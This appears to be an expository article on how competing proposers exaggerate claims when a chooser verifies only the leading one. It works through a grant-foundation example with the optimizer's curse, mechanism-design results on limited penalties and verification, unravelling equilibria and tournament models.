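# Strategic exaggeration by competing proposers when only the top claim is checked

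## Choosing by claims when only the leading claim is checked

Strategic exaggeration is the deliberate overstatement of a proposal's value by someone who wants it to win a competition. It arises when the person choosing cannot observe what each proposal is worth and has to rely on the proposers' claims, as grant-makers, employers and public buyers commonly do. Economists study it within mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for people who hold private information and pursue their own ends. In a common form of the problem, the person choosing can verify only one claim and checks the one made for the proposal that looks best.

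### One funder, five applications

Suppose a small foundation has one grant to give and five charities apply for it. Each charity states how many adults it would teach to read in a year with the money. The foundation's one programme officer has one free week, which is enough time to go through a single charity's records, call its former partners and redo its estimate from scratch. She ranks the applications by their stated numbers and examines the top one. If the number holds up, the charity gets the grant. If she finds that the charity inflated it on purpose, the foundation denies it the grant and bars it from the next few rounds. If none of the five promises clearly more than the evening school the foundation already supports, she renews the school's grant and examines none of the applications.

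The foundation is the chooser, the person or body that selects a proposal. Each charity is a proposer, which wants its own proposal to win and knows more about that proposal's value than the chooser does. The number on the form is the proposer's claim, and exaggeration is any amount the proposer knowingly adds to it. A charity that misjudges its enrolment in good faith is not exaggerating. The evening school is the default, the option the chooser takes without any check when no claim is high enough.

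The prize (V) is the value of winning to a proposer. If the officer catches a proposer exaggerating, it loses the prize and also incurs a penalty (L), which here is the grants it might have won in the rounds it has to sit out. She will not catch everyone, because records are patchy and she has other work. The check probability (q) is the chance that she verifies the leading claim and finds any exaggeration in it. She does not check the other four claims. All five charities know about this arrangement, called a winner-only check, when they fill in the form.

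Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) model a similar situation in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. A chooser has one indivisible prize, and each proposer privately knows what the chooser would gain by picking them. Each proposer states a value, and the chooser picks by a rule announced in advance, learning the winner's true value only afterwards. If the winner lied, the chooser can destroy a fixed fraction, but not all, of what the prize is worth to the winner. Their examples include an aid agency that reviews the winner of a grant competition and can debar it from later ones, and a college that can withdraw the rest of a scholarship. The penalty is limited because the winner enjoys part of the prize before losing it, a court may side with the winner, or the review may miss the lie. They cite a vendor who made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000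 food baskets meant for Syria, and whose punishment was debarment.

### Why one check looks like enough

Checking takes time, and checking an application that will lose anyway seems pointless. If the officer spent a week confirming the fourth-ranked charity's exact number, she would still give the grant to the first. Spending that week on the leader can stop a bad grant. Checking everyone also burdens the proposers, most of whom would gather evidence for a grant they won't get.

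Public buyers in the European Union reason this way when they check whether bidders are eligible. Each bidder fills in a self-declaration, stating for instance that it has paid its taxes, and the European Commission explains that only the winner then has to provide the documents. *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) normally requires the buyer to request them from its chosen bidder before awarding the contract, but allows it to ask any bidder earlier if the proper conduct of the procedure requires it. Automation may one day make it unnecessary to limit these checks. The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference* describes a reform under which connected national systems would check eligibility automatically, though it does not yet have a delivery date or a budget.

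The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a looser version of this approach. According to its *Just-In-Time Information (JIT)*, it may request some information only once an application is within fundable range. The reason, according to *Questions and Answers Table of Contents* from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, is to spare investigators who won't get awards a good deal of administrative work.

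These examples are milder than the foundation's case, because a false declaration of eligibility lets a bidder compete without moving it up the ranking, whereas the charities' numbers decide the ranking itself. Even so, Telles (2017), in *The European Single Procurement Document*, expected the European system to change how both bidders and buyers behave. Under the old rules, every bidder bore a certain cost for an uncertain benefit. Under the new ones, Telles argued, bidders may fail to comply for strategic reasons, and a buyer who has already seen the best bid may overlook flaws in the winner's papers, with more temptation the further that bid is ahead of the second. This is legal and economic reasoning without data, but it points to the weakness in the case for checking only the leader, which is that it takes the claims as given. A proposer deciding what to write knows that an exaggerated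 claim brings no penalty if it loses, so the proposer benefits from exaggerating whenever the added chance of winning outweighs the expected penalty from a check.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose first that all five charities are honest. The officer should still expect the winner to fall short of its claim.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The optimizer's curse is the amount by which the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate. Selection causes this shortfall even when every estimate is honest and unbiased (right on average). In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the analyst picks the highest of the three, which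 averages 0.85. Because the option is still worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85, or 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

The direction of the effect does not depend on the bell curve or on the options having equal worth. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Here, "the pick" is the option with the highest estimate, and "the best" is the option with the highest true value.

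1. The pick's estimate minus the pick's true value is at least as large as the pick's estimate minus the best's true value, because no option is truly worth more than the best.
2. That second quantity is at least as large as the best's estimate minus the best's true value, because no option has a higher estimate than the pick.
3. The last quantity averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased.

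The average shortfall of the pick therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever errors sometimes make the pick differ from the best.

The size of the curse depends on how hard the options are to tell apart. When Smith and Winkler spread the three true values to −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment fell to 0.54, and the analyst found the truly best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected and attributed to a faulty simulation. The corrected figures show the curse shrinking much more slowly as the options separate than the original figures did. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all five charities rely on the same census of adults who cannot read, a mistake in the census moves every claim together, so picking the highest claim does not select for that mistake.

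Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, points out that the curse makes the naive estimate of a decision's results too optimistic, but does not make the decision itself bad. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Decisions do suffer when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes whose true effects came from the same distribution. The evaluator's errors were four times as large for half of the programmes as for the rest. The programme with the highest estimate came from the noisier half 93% of the time, and picking it was usually the wrong choice.

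Claims can be greatly overstated even when nobody lies. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data built so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. Employment gains still appeared to be around 60% under the usual evaluation method, which scores the chosen policy with a model's predictions of unobserved outcomes. Published studies of real refugee placement had reported gains of 22–75%. Those gains may still be real, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates with a sounder method. But 53 of the 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues surveyed in *Management Science* used the usual, flawed method. The overstatement in the simulation came from the model's systematic errors as well as its random ones, because a search for the best policy exploits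 both equally readily.

### Five proposers with honest errors

Real applications differ in worth, so a more useful example varies both the true values and the errors. Five proposers apply. The true values of their proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is the average application's value. Each honest claim equals the true value plus an independent error, also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The figures are illustrative and follow from standard results on the normal distribution.

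The variances of value and error add, so claims have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.163, so the leading claim averages 1.163 × 1.41 = 1.64. Half of the variance in claims comes from true values and half from errors, so a proposal's true value is on average half its claim. The leading proposal's true value therefore averages 0.82, and its claim exceeds that value by an average of 0.82.

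For other spreads, write τ for the standard deviation of true values, σ for that of errors, and m for the expected highest of n standard normal draws. Then:

- average leading claim = m √(τ² + σ²)
- average true value of the leading proposal = m τ² / √(τ² + σ²)
- average gap = m σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the gap in the equivalent form m σ √(1 − λ), where λ is the reliability of the claims, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true values. Here λ is one half. If λ were zero, all proposals would be equally good and the gap would be Smith and Winkler's 1.16.

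In the foundation example, suppose the average application would teach 300 adults and one unit is 100 adults. On average, the leading charity then claims 464 and teaches 382. Choosing among the five by lottery would yield 300, and choosing with perfect knowledge of all five would yield 416. Choosing by honest but noisy claims therefore achieves about 70% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring over a lottery.

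The officer can remove the surprise with a correction from Bayesian statistics, which treats a claim as evidence to combine with what she knew beforehand. She starts from the average for such applications and moves only part of the way towards the claim:

corrected estimate = average + w × (claim − average), with w = 1 / (1 + (σ/τ)²)

With equal spreads w is one half, so in the running example she halves the claim from 1.64 to 0.82, which lowers 464 adults to 382. She doesn't need to deduct more for the number of rivals. The halved figure is the average true value of all proposals with that claim, whether they win or lose. When values and errors are independent, the rivals' claims contain no information about this proposal. Smith and Winkler showed that a chooser who ranks options by estimates corrected this way expects no disappointment.

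When all claims are equally reliable, the correction changes what the chooser should expect but not how the claims rank. In titotal's simulation, where reliability varied, it also changed the choice. The correction gave the well-evidenced programmes a weight of 0.8 and the noisy ones 0.2, and the evaluator went from choosing correctly about 30% of the time to about 75%.

The right weight is hard to find because a chooser can see how widely claims vary but not how much of that variation is error. Organisations with a long record of similar decisions can estimate how much is error. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* for product experiments at Meta, where the experiments selected for launch tend to have inflated results. A foundation that makes one grant a year has no such record and must guess.

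### Honest error and exaggeration

Now let the charities exaggerate. For any proposal,

claim − true value = honest error + exaggeration

and for the leading proposal the averages of the two parts add up in the same way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five proposers adds exactly 1 to an honest claim. The ranking stays the same and so does the winner.

| Averages for the leading proposal | All honest | Everyone adds 1 |
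|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1.64 | 2.64 |
| True value | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gap | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| of which honest error favoured by selection | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| of which exaggeration | 0 | 1.00 |
| Estimate after halving the claim | 0.82 | 1.32 |

Halving the claim no longer works because it removes only half of the exaggeration, so the officer still expects 0.50 too much. She would have to subtract 1 before halving, which requires her to know how much the proposers added. She cannot learn this from results alone. Comparing promises with outcomes, for a set of transport projects say, shows only the total shortfall, which combines exaggeration with honest overestimation, and even an entirely honest winner in this example falls short by 0.82 on average. To find exaggeration, the officer has to establish what the charity believed when it made the claim.

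Exaggeration also differs from honest error because it responds to the rules. Doubling the penalty does nothing to a good-faith misjudgement of enrolment, but it may well change how much a charity exaggerates. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, values lie between a known minimum and a known maximum. When the rule is simply that the highest claim wins, everyone claims the maximum in the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no proposer gains by changing theirs alone. A proposer of low value who tells the truth will almost certainly lose, and so gives up very little by lying and risking part of a prize that honesty would hardly ever have won. Once the weak proposers inflate their claims, the middling ones have to follow, and then the strong ones. The result is pooling, in which proposers of different quality make the same claim, so the chooser can't tell them apart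 and has to pick at random. This happens even though the chooser always learns the winner's true value and always punishes the lie, because the punishment takes only part of the prize. In the running example, a random pick has an average true value of 0, against 0.82 when everyone is honest.

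## Working out when exaggeration pays

An honest proposer has a small chance of winning the whole prize, while one who exaggerates has a larger chance of winning a prize that the chooser may take back. Calculating the expected value of each option shows how much checking is needed to keep proposers honest. When the highest claim wins, checking slightly less than that may have no effect.

### The proposer's calculation

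Let h be a proposer's chance of having the leading claim if it is honest, and e its chance if it exaggerates.

1. An honest leader receives the prize whether or not the chooser checks, so an honest claim is worth hV.
2. An exaggerating leader escapes detection with probability 1 − q and gains V. With probability q the chooser catches it, and it gets no prize and also loses L.
3. On average, leading is therefore worth (1 − q)V − qL to an exaggerator. This equals rV, where r = 1 − q(1 + L/V).
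4. An exaggerated claim is worth e × rV, so exaggeration pays whenever er is greater than h.

The retained share (r) is the fraction of the prize that an exaggerating winner keeps on average. With V = 100, L = 25 and q = 0.64, r is 1 − 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.2, so an exaggerating winner keeps 20 on average.

These formulas are illustrative, but they fit the model of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in which the chooser destroys a fraction c of the winner's payoff, leaving a retained share of 1 − c. In an earlier version, *Mechanism Design with Ex-post Verification and Limited Punishments* (2014), they calculate the expected penalty by multiplying the chance of verification by the most the winner can lose.

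Once r falls to zero, exaggeration cannot pay for anyone, however poor their honest chances. Setting r to zero and solving for q gives the critical check probability:

critical q = V / (V + L)

For a prize worth 100:

| Penalty beyond the prize (L) | Critical check probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.20 |

If losing the prize is the only penalty, the officer has to check every leader and catch every exaggeration. She can miss one in five when L = 25 and four in five when L = 400, but for L to reach 400, a ban would have to cost a charity as much as four more grants. The formula also assumes that when she catches a leader exaggerating, the next proposer in line faces the same check.

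In *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, Ertemel (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a different problem, in which an authority divides a limited fund among claimants who may add an unproven amount to a documented claim. The audit probability needed to deter a false claim is the gain from the lie divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction. This probability falls towards zero as the sanction grows, so a chooser with unlimited penalties would hardly need to check anyone. The problem is interesting only because institutions limit what they can take from a liar.

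In Ertemel's version, a caught claimant still receives its honest award, so the gain in the formula is only the extra amount it would get by lying. Similarly, in a contest, a strong proposer already has a good chance of winning honestly, so it gains less by lying and less checking is needed to deter it. The check probability that deters a particular proposer is (1 − h/e) × V/(V + L), where h is its chance of leading if it is honest and e is its chance if it exaggerates. If exaggerating would only double a charity's chance of leading, half the critical probability is enough. The full critical probability is needed for proposers with no honest chance of winning, including any whose proposal is worth less than the default.

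At exactly the critical probability, those proposers are indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Ertemel notes that honest reporting may not be the only equilibrium at that point. In the contest, everyone claiming the maximum is also an equilibrium at r = 0, since nobody gains by being the only one to claim less. A chooser who wants to rule that out should set the probability slightly above the critical value.

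When only the winner is checked, a losing exaggerator faces no penalty, so the chance e multiplies the expected penalty as well as the prize. Suppose a charity has a 1% chance of leading if it is honest and a 20% chance if it exaggerates, with V = 100, L = 25 and q = 0.64 as before. Honesty is worth 1 to the charity and exaggeration is worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4. If the officer instead checked every claim with the same probability and penalized every exaggerator she caught, exaggeration would be worth 0.36 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.64 × 25 = −8.8. The second policy would deter this charity and the first would not, although the penalty and the quality of the check are the same.

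### How honesty unravels among five proposers

The calculation so far takes the chances h and e as given, but they depend on what the other proposers do. In one example, five proposers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each knows only its own value. Each may claim any value up to 1. The highest claim wins, the chooser breaks ties at random, and the retained share is 0.2.

Suppose first that the other four proposers are honest. A proposer with value x then wins with an honest claim only if all four rivals have lower values, which has probability x⁴. If it claims 1 instead, it is practically certain to win and keeps a fifth of the prize on average. Exaggerating is the better choice when x⁴ is below 0.2, that is, when x is below 0.67. About two-thirds of proposers would therefore exaggerate even if they trusted everyone else to be honest.

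Now suppose that all proposers with proposals worth less than 0.67 claim 1. A stronger proposer that stays honest can win only if its four rivals' proposals are all worth at least 0.67 but less than its own. Even for a proposal worth almost 1, the chance of this is only 0.33⁴, or 1.2%. If the stronger proposer also claims 1, it ties with any rivals that did the same and wins the draw 30% of the time, which is worth 6% of the prize after the expected penalty. The table shows what each choice is worth when the prize is 100.

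| True value | Honest claim, others honest | Claim of 1, others honest | Honest claim, once those below 0.67 claim 1 | Claim of 1, once those below 0.67 claim 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 20 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 24.0 | 20 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 65.6 | 20 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

Even the proposer worth 0.9 now does better by claiming 1. When all five claim 1, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and an expected payoff of 4 after the penalty. If only one proposer went back to being honest, it would get nothing, so all five keep claiming 1. The chooser is then picking at random, so the chosen proposal is worth 0.5 on average, whereas the best of five honest proposals would average 0.83.

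The proposers do badly as well. Before learning its own value, each expects 4, compared with 20 in an honest contest. Only those with values below 0.45 do better than they would if everyone were honest. Those with higher values would benefit from stricter checks, even though they exaggerate too.

If exaggerating winners keep a smaller share of the prize, this reasoning takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion. When they keep only 1% on average, proposers with values below 0.32 are the first to gain by claiming 1. Once they exaggerate, claiming 1 also pays for those below 0.59, then for those below 0.83, and then for everyone. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk use the same kind of step-by-step elimination to prove their result for two or more proposers, any continuous distribution of values and any penalty smaller than the whole prize.

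Under this selection rule, checking therefore doesn't help the chooser until the check probability passes a critical level. With V = 100 and L = 25, that level is 0.80. Raising the probability from 0 to 0.79 leaves the average chosen value at 0.5, but raising it just past 0.80 makes everyone honest and lifts the average to 0.83. A chooser who doubled the number of checks but stayed below the critical level would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that checks don't work.

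At the other extreme, where nobody checks, r is 1 and every proposer below the maximum gains by claiming it. A related result comes from company takeovers, where interested buyers often make nonbinding offers before the seller decides whom to admit to the auction. Yan (2026), in *Pre-auction strategic communication*, describes a model by Ye (2007) in which offers are free and the seller admits the buyers who make the highest ones. That model has no symmetric equilibrium in which buyers with higher values make higher offers, even though buyers must pay to take part in the auction and some would therefore rather not be admitted against strong competition.

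### What the result depends on

Several of the model's assumptions help produce this sharp boundary between honesty and a lottery, which is unlikely to appear in practice exactly as modeled.

The first is a ceiling on claims. Without one, and with the same penalty for every lie, each exaggerator would want to claim slightly more than the rest, so no set of claims would be stable. Most real contests have a ceiling, though it may be unwritten. An application scored out of ten has an explicit one, and a charity cannot promise to teach more adults than live in its district.

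Claims without a ceiling can stay informative if bigger lies carry bigger penalties. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study one informed sender who wants to seem better than it is, with no upper limit on values or messages. They find equilibria in which the sender always inflates, yet each true value leads to a different message. A reader who knows the pattern can work out the true value, while a credulous reader is deceived. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a ceiling. Senders with low values still inflate by recognisable amounts, but those with high values run out of room and crowd together on the highest messages. Some crowding remains however large the penalty for lying, though it shrinks as the penalty grows. Neither model has rival senders, so they cannot predict the outcome of a contest. They do show that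 inflated claims can still carry information, and that information is lost when proposers of different quality make the same claim.

The contest also requires the penalty to be the same whatever the size of the lie, an assumption that Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call restrictive in their 2014 paper. A charity caught claiming 1 loses the same amount whether its proposal is worth 0.9 or 0.1, so a proposer that lies at all might as well claim the maximum. A penalty that grew with the lie would be largest for the weakest proposers, who start the unravelling and need the largest lies.

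The same paper assumes that the chooser never mistakes a truthful claim for a lie. That is optimistic when honest proposers make errors, because those whose errors flatter their proposals tend to end up in the lead (the optimizer's curse). With a prize of 100 and L = 400, an honest winner facing a 5% chance of a wrongful finding loses 25 on average, a quarter of the prize. Heavy penalties allow the officer to check less often, but they also increase what honest charities lose when she makes a mistake, which reduces the advantage of being honest.

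Finally, the proposers in the model have no scruples, while real people have some. Kartik points to experiments that suggest people are averse to lying, and in which senders often reveal more than self-interest would predict. How much this helps the chooser depends on who has the scruples. Suppose each of the five proposers has an even chance of being someone who never exaggerates. With r = 0.2, all the others still gain by claiming 1, and all five proposers are honest in an average of one contest in 32. The average chosen value therefore rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The main effect is that honest proposers rarely win. Each wins about 1% of the time, compared with 39% for each of the others.

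A mild dislike of lying that everyone shares has a larger effect. Suppose the prize is 100 and each proposer would give up 5 to avoid telling a lie, whether or not the lie succeeds. Joining four others at the maximum is worth only 4, so some proposers would rather be honest, and full pooling breaks down. Complete honesty would require an aversion of 20, because a claim of 1 is worth 20 to a hopeless proposer when everyone else is honest.

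The effort of faking evidence discourages exaggeration in the same way as an aversion to lying. Kartik lists both, along with random audits, as sources of lying costs. An exaggerator bears the effort and the discomfort even if it loses, whereas a check on only the winner can hurt only the leader. An application form that demands documents that take a lot of work to fake may therefore deter weak proposers who would not be deterred by the threat of a later check.

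### Checking before and after the award

In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, the chooser learns the truth only after the award. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), the chooser can pay for a check before the award. The check always reveals the true value, and a proposer caught lying gets nothing. If the chooser always checks the highest claim, honesty becomes each proposer's best choice and the best proposal wins. Here L = 0 and q = 1, so the retained share is zero. In the five-proposer example, the chooser would get 0.83, less the cost of one check.

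The chooser can skip some checks without encouraging lies. In the best rule that Ben-Porath and colleagues find, one favoured proposer wins unchecked, whatever it claims, unless a rival's claim passes a threshold. If a rival's claim does pass, the chooser checks the highest claim, and a proposer caught lying gets nothing. Exaggeration doesn't help the favoured proposer in either case. As the foundation's default, the evening school is in a similar position.

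The contrast between the two models makes the timing of the check look decisive, but Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk call it "not essential". If their chooser could recover the whole prize with certainty and had to pay for checks, they write, their model would become equivalent to the other one. Two versions of the foundation's procedure illustrate why, both with a grant worth 100 and no penalty beyond it:

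- The officer checks before the award, but patchy records hide one exaggeration in five. An exaggerating leader keeps the full grant 20% of the time.
- The officer always learns the truth a year after the award, by which time the charity has spent a fifth of the grant. An exaggerating winner always keeps 20 and returns 80.

The retained share, r, is 0.2 either way, so a charity that cares only about its average gain faces the same calculation, and the same unravelling follows. A flawless check would reduce r to zero if it came before the award, or if it came afterwards and recovered all the money. A late check that fails to recover a fifth of the money could also make up for it with a ban that costs the charity another 20.

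*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li 2017) combines both models. It reduces to Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model when checks are free, and to the earlier one when the penalty equals the whole prize. Proposers are honest only if the weakest proposer's chance of winning is at least (1 − cq) times the chance that any other claim would bring, where q is the probability that the winner is checked and c is the share of the prize that a caught liar loses. If the chooser always checks and takes the whole prize from a caught liar, the required chance is zero, and she can simply give the prize to the highest claim. If the penalty is smaller, the weakest proposer needs some chance of winning even when the chooser always checks, and giving the prize to the highest claim leaves that proposer with none.

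How much a chooser can take from a winner often depends on when the chooser checks. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) note that a chooser who checks before the award can withhold the prize, while a winner who already holds it keeps some of the benefit. In their model the chooser can never take the prize back, so r would be 1 in a single contest. They build penalties out of later contests among the same participants, much as the foundation does with its ban. With their method, the total loss from poor choices does not grow with the number of rounds, and the expected number of audits grows only logarithmically. A funder that expects never to see its applicants again cannot use this penalty and depends more on checking before it pays.

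With an early check, deterrence also depends on who gets the prize after the officer catches the leader. Suppose all five charities claim the maximum, with V = 100, L = 25 and q = 0.8, the critical probability. Leading is then worth nothing to an exaggerator. But if the officer has used up her free week and gives the grant unchecked to one of the other four, each charity can expect to gain 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 16 from the chance that she catches somebody else. A charity with an honest, lower claim would get none of this, so the critical probability no longer deters anyone. She can restore deterrence by renewing the evening school's grant whenever the leader fails the check, or by checking the replacement too. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a variant of the second remedy, in which the chooser picks another proposer at random, checks it, and awards the prize only if its claim was true.

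An early check also lets the officer stop a bad grant before the money is gone. But once everyone claims the maximum, catching the leader only brings in another exaggerator worth 0.5 on average, so the result improves only if the default is worth more than that. She may also want to break her rule. If the leader claimed 1 and turns out to be worth 0.9, funding it anyway looks much better than starting again with a random replacement. Charities that expect her to give in can exaggerate without risk whenever their proposals are good enough for her to fund anyway. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk exclude this by assuming the chooser can commit to the selection rule and the penalties in advance.

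## Deciding how many proposers to invite

If charities were always honest, the officer would want as many applications as she could get. In the running example, the winner of an honest contest would teach 340 adults on average with two applicants, 382 with five and 432 with twenty. But the number of rivals also changes what each charity writes on its form. With more rivals, an honest charity has less to lose by exaggerating, and when the officer checks only the winner, each charity is also less likely to be checked.

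### More rivals, more temptation

Take again the contest with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a retained share (r) of 0.2. With five proposers, those worth less than 0.67 gained by claiming 1 even if they expected their rivals to be honest. With n proposers, one of value x wins honestly with probability xⁿ⁻¹, so the general formula is

cutoff = r^(1/(n − 1))

The table also shows how a proposer of median value fares. Its last column gives the check probability that would keep this proposer honest when V = 100 and L = 25.

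| Proposers | Cutoff | Median proposer's honest chance of winning | Check probability that deters the median proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 6% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.0002% | 0.80 |

With two proposers, only the weakest fifth gain by claiming the maximum, but with twenty, more than nine in ten do. The check probability needed to deter everyone is 0.80 in all three contests, because the weakest proposer has no chance of winning honestly against even one rival. An officer who can check that reliably need not worry about how many charities apply, but if checks are less reliable, each new applicant gives the others more reason to exaggerate.

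Below the critical probability, the unravelling described earlier leads everyone to claim 1, however many proposers there are. With five or twenty proposers, this takes two rounds of reasoning. With two proposers, it takes seven, as the cutoff rises from 0.20 through 0.38, 0.54, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.94 before it covers everyone. Real proposers may not think that far ahead. If they stop after one round, four-fifths stay honest in a contest of two, but only a third do in a contest of five.

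Any proposer in this example can claim the maximum, which makes lying unusually powerful. Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *The Rise of Manipulation in Stiff Competitions*, study a much weaker kind of manipulation. It raises a contestant's score by a fixed amount with some probability and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. Winners who manipulate can lose most of the prize, while losers face no penalty. Even so, once there are enough contestants, all of them manipulate in equilibrium, including the strongest. The weakest start because they have almost nothing to lose, and stronger contestants follow as the field grows. Increasing the penalty for winners raises the necessary number of contestants only logarithmically. The result also holds with a penalty for losers if their chance of incurring it shrinks fast enough as the field grows.

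In a variant of the uniform example, adding proposers makes a small lie worthwhile. Suppose a proposer worth 0.8 can exaggerate by only 0.1, while its rivals are honest and r is still 0.2. Against four rivals, it wins 41% of the time if it is honest and 66% if it exaggerates. After the expected penalty, exaggerating is worth only 13% of the prize, so the proposer stays honest. Each further rival multiplies the chance of winning by 0.8 if the proposer is honest and by 0.9 if it exaggerates. With fifteen or more proposers, exaggerating makes it more than five times as likely to win, which outweighs the expected loss of four-fifths of the prize.

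### A tournament model of exaggeration

These models treat exaggeration as a yes-or-no decision. Finding out how much proposers exaggerate when bigger lies carry bigger penalties requires a different model, and labour economics has one that adapts easily. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed firms that pay workers by rank. In their basic model, two workers each choose how much to invest in skill, luck raises or lowers their output, and the one who produces more gets the larger prize. Each worker invests until the cost of a little more skill equals the value of the extra chance of winning the larger prize.

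In the illustrative version below, exaggeration replaces investment, and there can be any number of identical proposers. Each chooses an exaggeration b before learning its own estimate, as a charity might decide how optimistic its forecasts should be before working out any particular one. It then claims its honest estimate plus b, and the highest claim wins the prize V. The chooser checks the winner with probability q. A checked winner keeps the prize but pays a penalty of kb²/2, where k sets the severity, so doubling the exaggeration quadruples the penalty.

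In the earlier calculation, h was the honest chance of winning. From here on, it is the expected highest of n standard normal draws, divided by the standard deviation of claims. The equilibrium follows in four steps.

1. When all proposers exaggerate equally, each wins with probability 1/n. For normally distributed claims, a proposer that adds a small extra amount raises its chance of winning by h/n times that amount.
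2. Winning is worth V − qkb²/2 on average, so the benefit of a little more exaggeration is (h/n)(V − qkb²/2) per unit.
3. The cost is a larger expected penalty, which the proposer faces only if it wins. Per unit of exaggeration, this cost is qkb/n.
4. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost. The n cancels, leaving h(V − qkb²/2) = qkb, a quadratic equation in b.

Its positive solution is

b = [√(1 + 2h²V/(qk)) − 1] / h

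Now suppose instead that the chooser checks every proposer with probability q, and that exaggerators pay whether they win or lose. The benefit of a little more exaggeration is hV/n and the cost is qkb, so

b = hV/(nqk)

In the running example the standard deviation of claims is 1.41. With V/(qk) = 2, the results are:

| Proposers | h | Exaggeration if only the winner faces a check | Exaggeration if everyone faces a check |
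|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.13 |

More competition increases exaggeration when only the winner is checked and reduces it when everyone is checked. In a larger field, a slightly higher claim is less likely to decide the contest. As the field grows from two proposers to twenty, the extra chance of winning from each unit of exaggeration (h/n) falls by two-thirds, from 0.20 to 0.07. If everyone is checked, the expected penalty for a given lie stays the same while its benefit shrinks, so proposers exaggerate less. If only the winner is checked, the chance of being penalized for the lie falls by nine-tenths, from one in two to one in twenty. The penalty becomes less likely much faster than the benefit shrinks, so proposers exaggerate more.

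In this example, exaggeration under the winner-only check increases with the number of proposers but always stays below 2, because at 2 the expected penalty would equal the whole prize.

Checking all twenty proposers with the same probability takes twenty times as much work as checking only the winner. Checking one of the twenty at random would not have the same effect, because each proposer's chance of being checked would shrink as the number of proposers grew.

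Lazear and Rosen warn that an equilibrium of this kind may not exist unless chance plays a large enough part in the outcome. With the figures used here, it exists under both kinds of check.

The direction of the two effects also depends on the shape of the noise. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments*, extend the Lazear–Rosen model to any number of contestants and a wide range of distributions of luck. Their contestants bear the burden of effort whether they win or lose, as exaggerators do when everyone faces a check. As the number of contestants grows, each one's effort falls if luck follows a bell curve, stays the same if luck is uniform, and rises if the best draws are the most common. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* describes a similar pattern, with effort rising in larger groups if good draws are common and falling if they are rare.

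The winner-only check depends on a different feature of the distribution, h, which is n times the extra chance of winning that a small exaggeration gives. In Ryvkin and Drugov's model, h also determines the contestants' total effort when the cost of effort is quadratic. They show that h rises with the number of contestants if the distribution has an increasing failure rate, which means roughly that the higher a draw already is, the less likely it is to go much higher. The normal and uniform distributions have this property. Heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, where a few draws lie far above the rest, have a decreasing failure rate, and for them h falls as the number of contestants rises.

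If a few charities' honest estimates were far larger than the others, adding applicants could reduce exaggeration even when the foundation checks only the winner, provided an equilibrium of this kind still existed. The largest estimate would usually win by a wide margin, so a small exaggeration would seldom change the result. But local populations limit how many literacy students a charity can reach, so the bell curve probably describes these forecasts better.

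### Less believable claims, better choices

The honest part of the winner's shortfall also grows with the field. In the running example the optimizer's curse equals h, because it is h times the variance of the honest errors and that variance is 1. The next table combines it with exaggeration under the winner-only check. (Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their rounded parts.)

| Proposers | Optimizer's curse | Exaggeration | Total gap | True value of the leading proposal |
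|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.95 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 2.70 | 1.32 |

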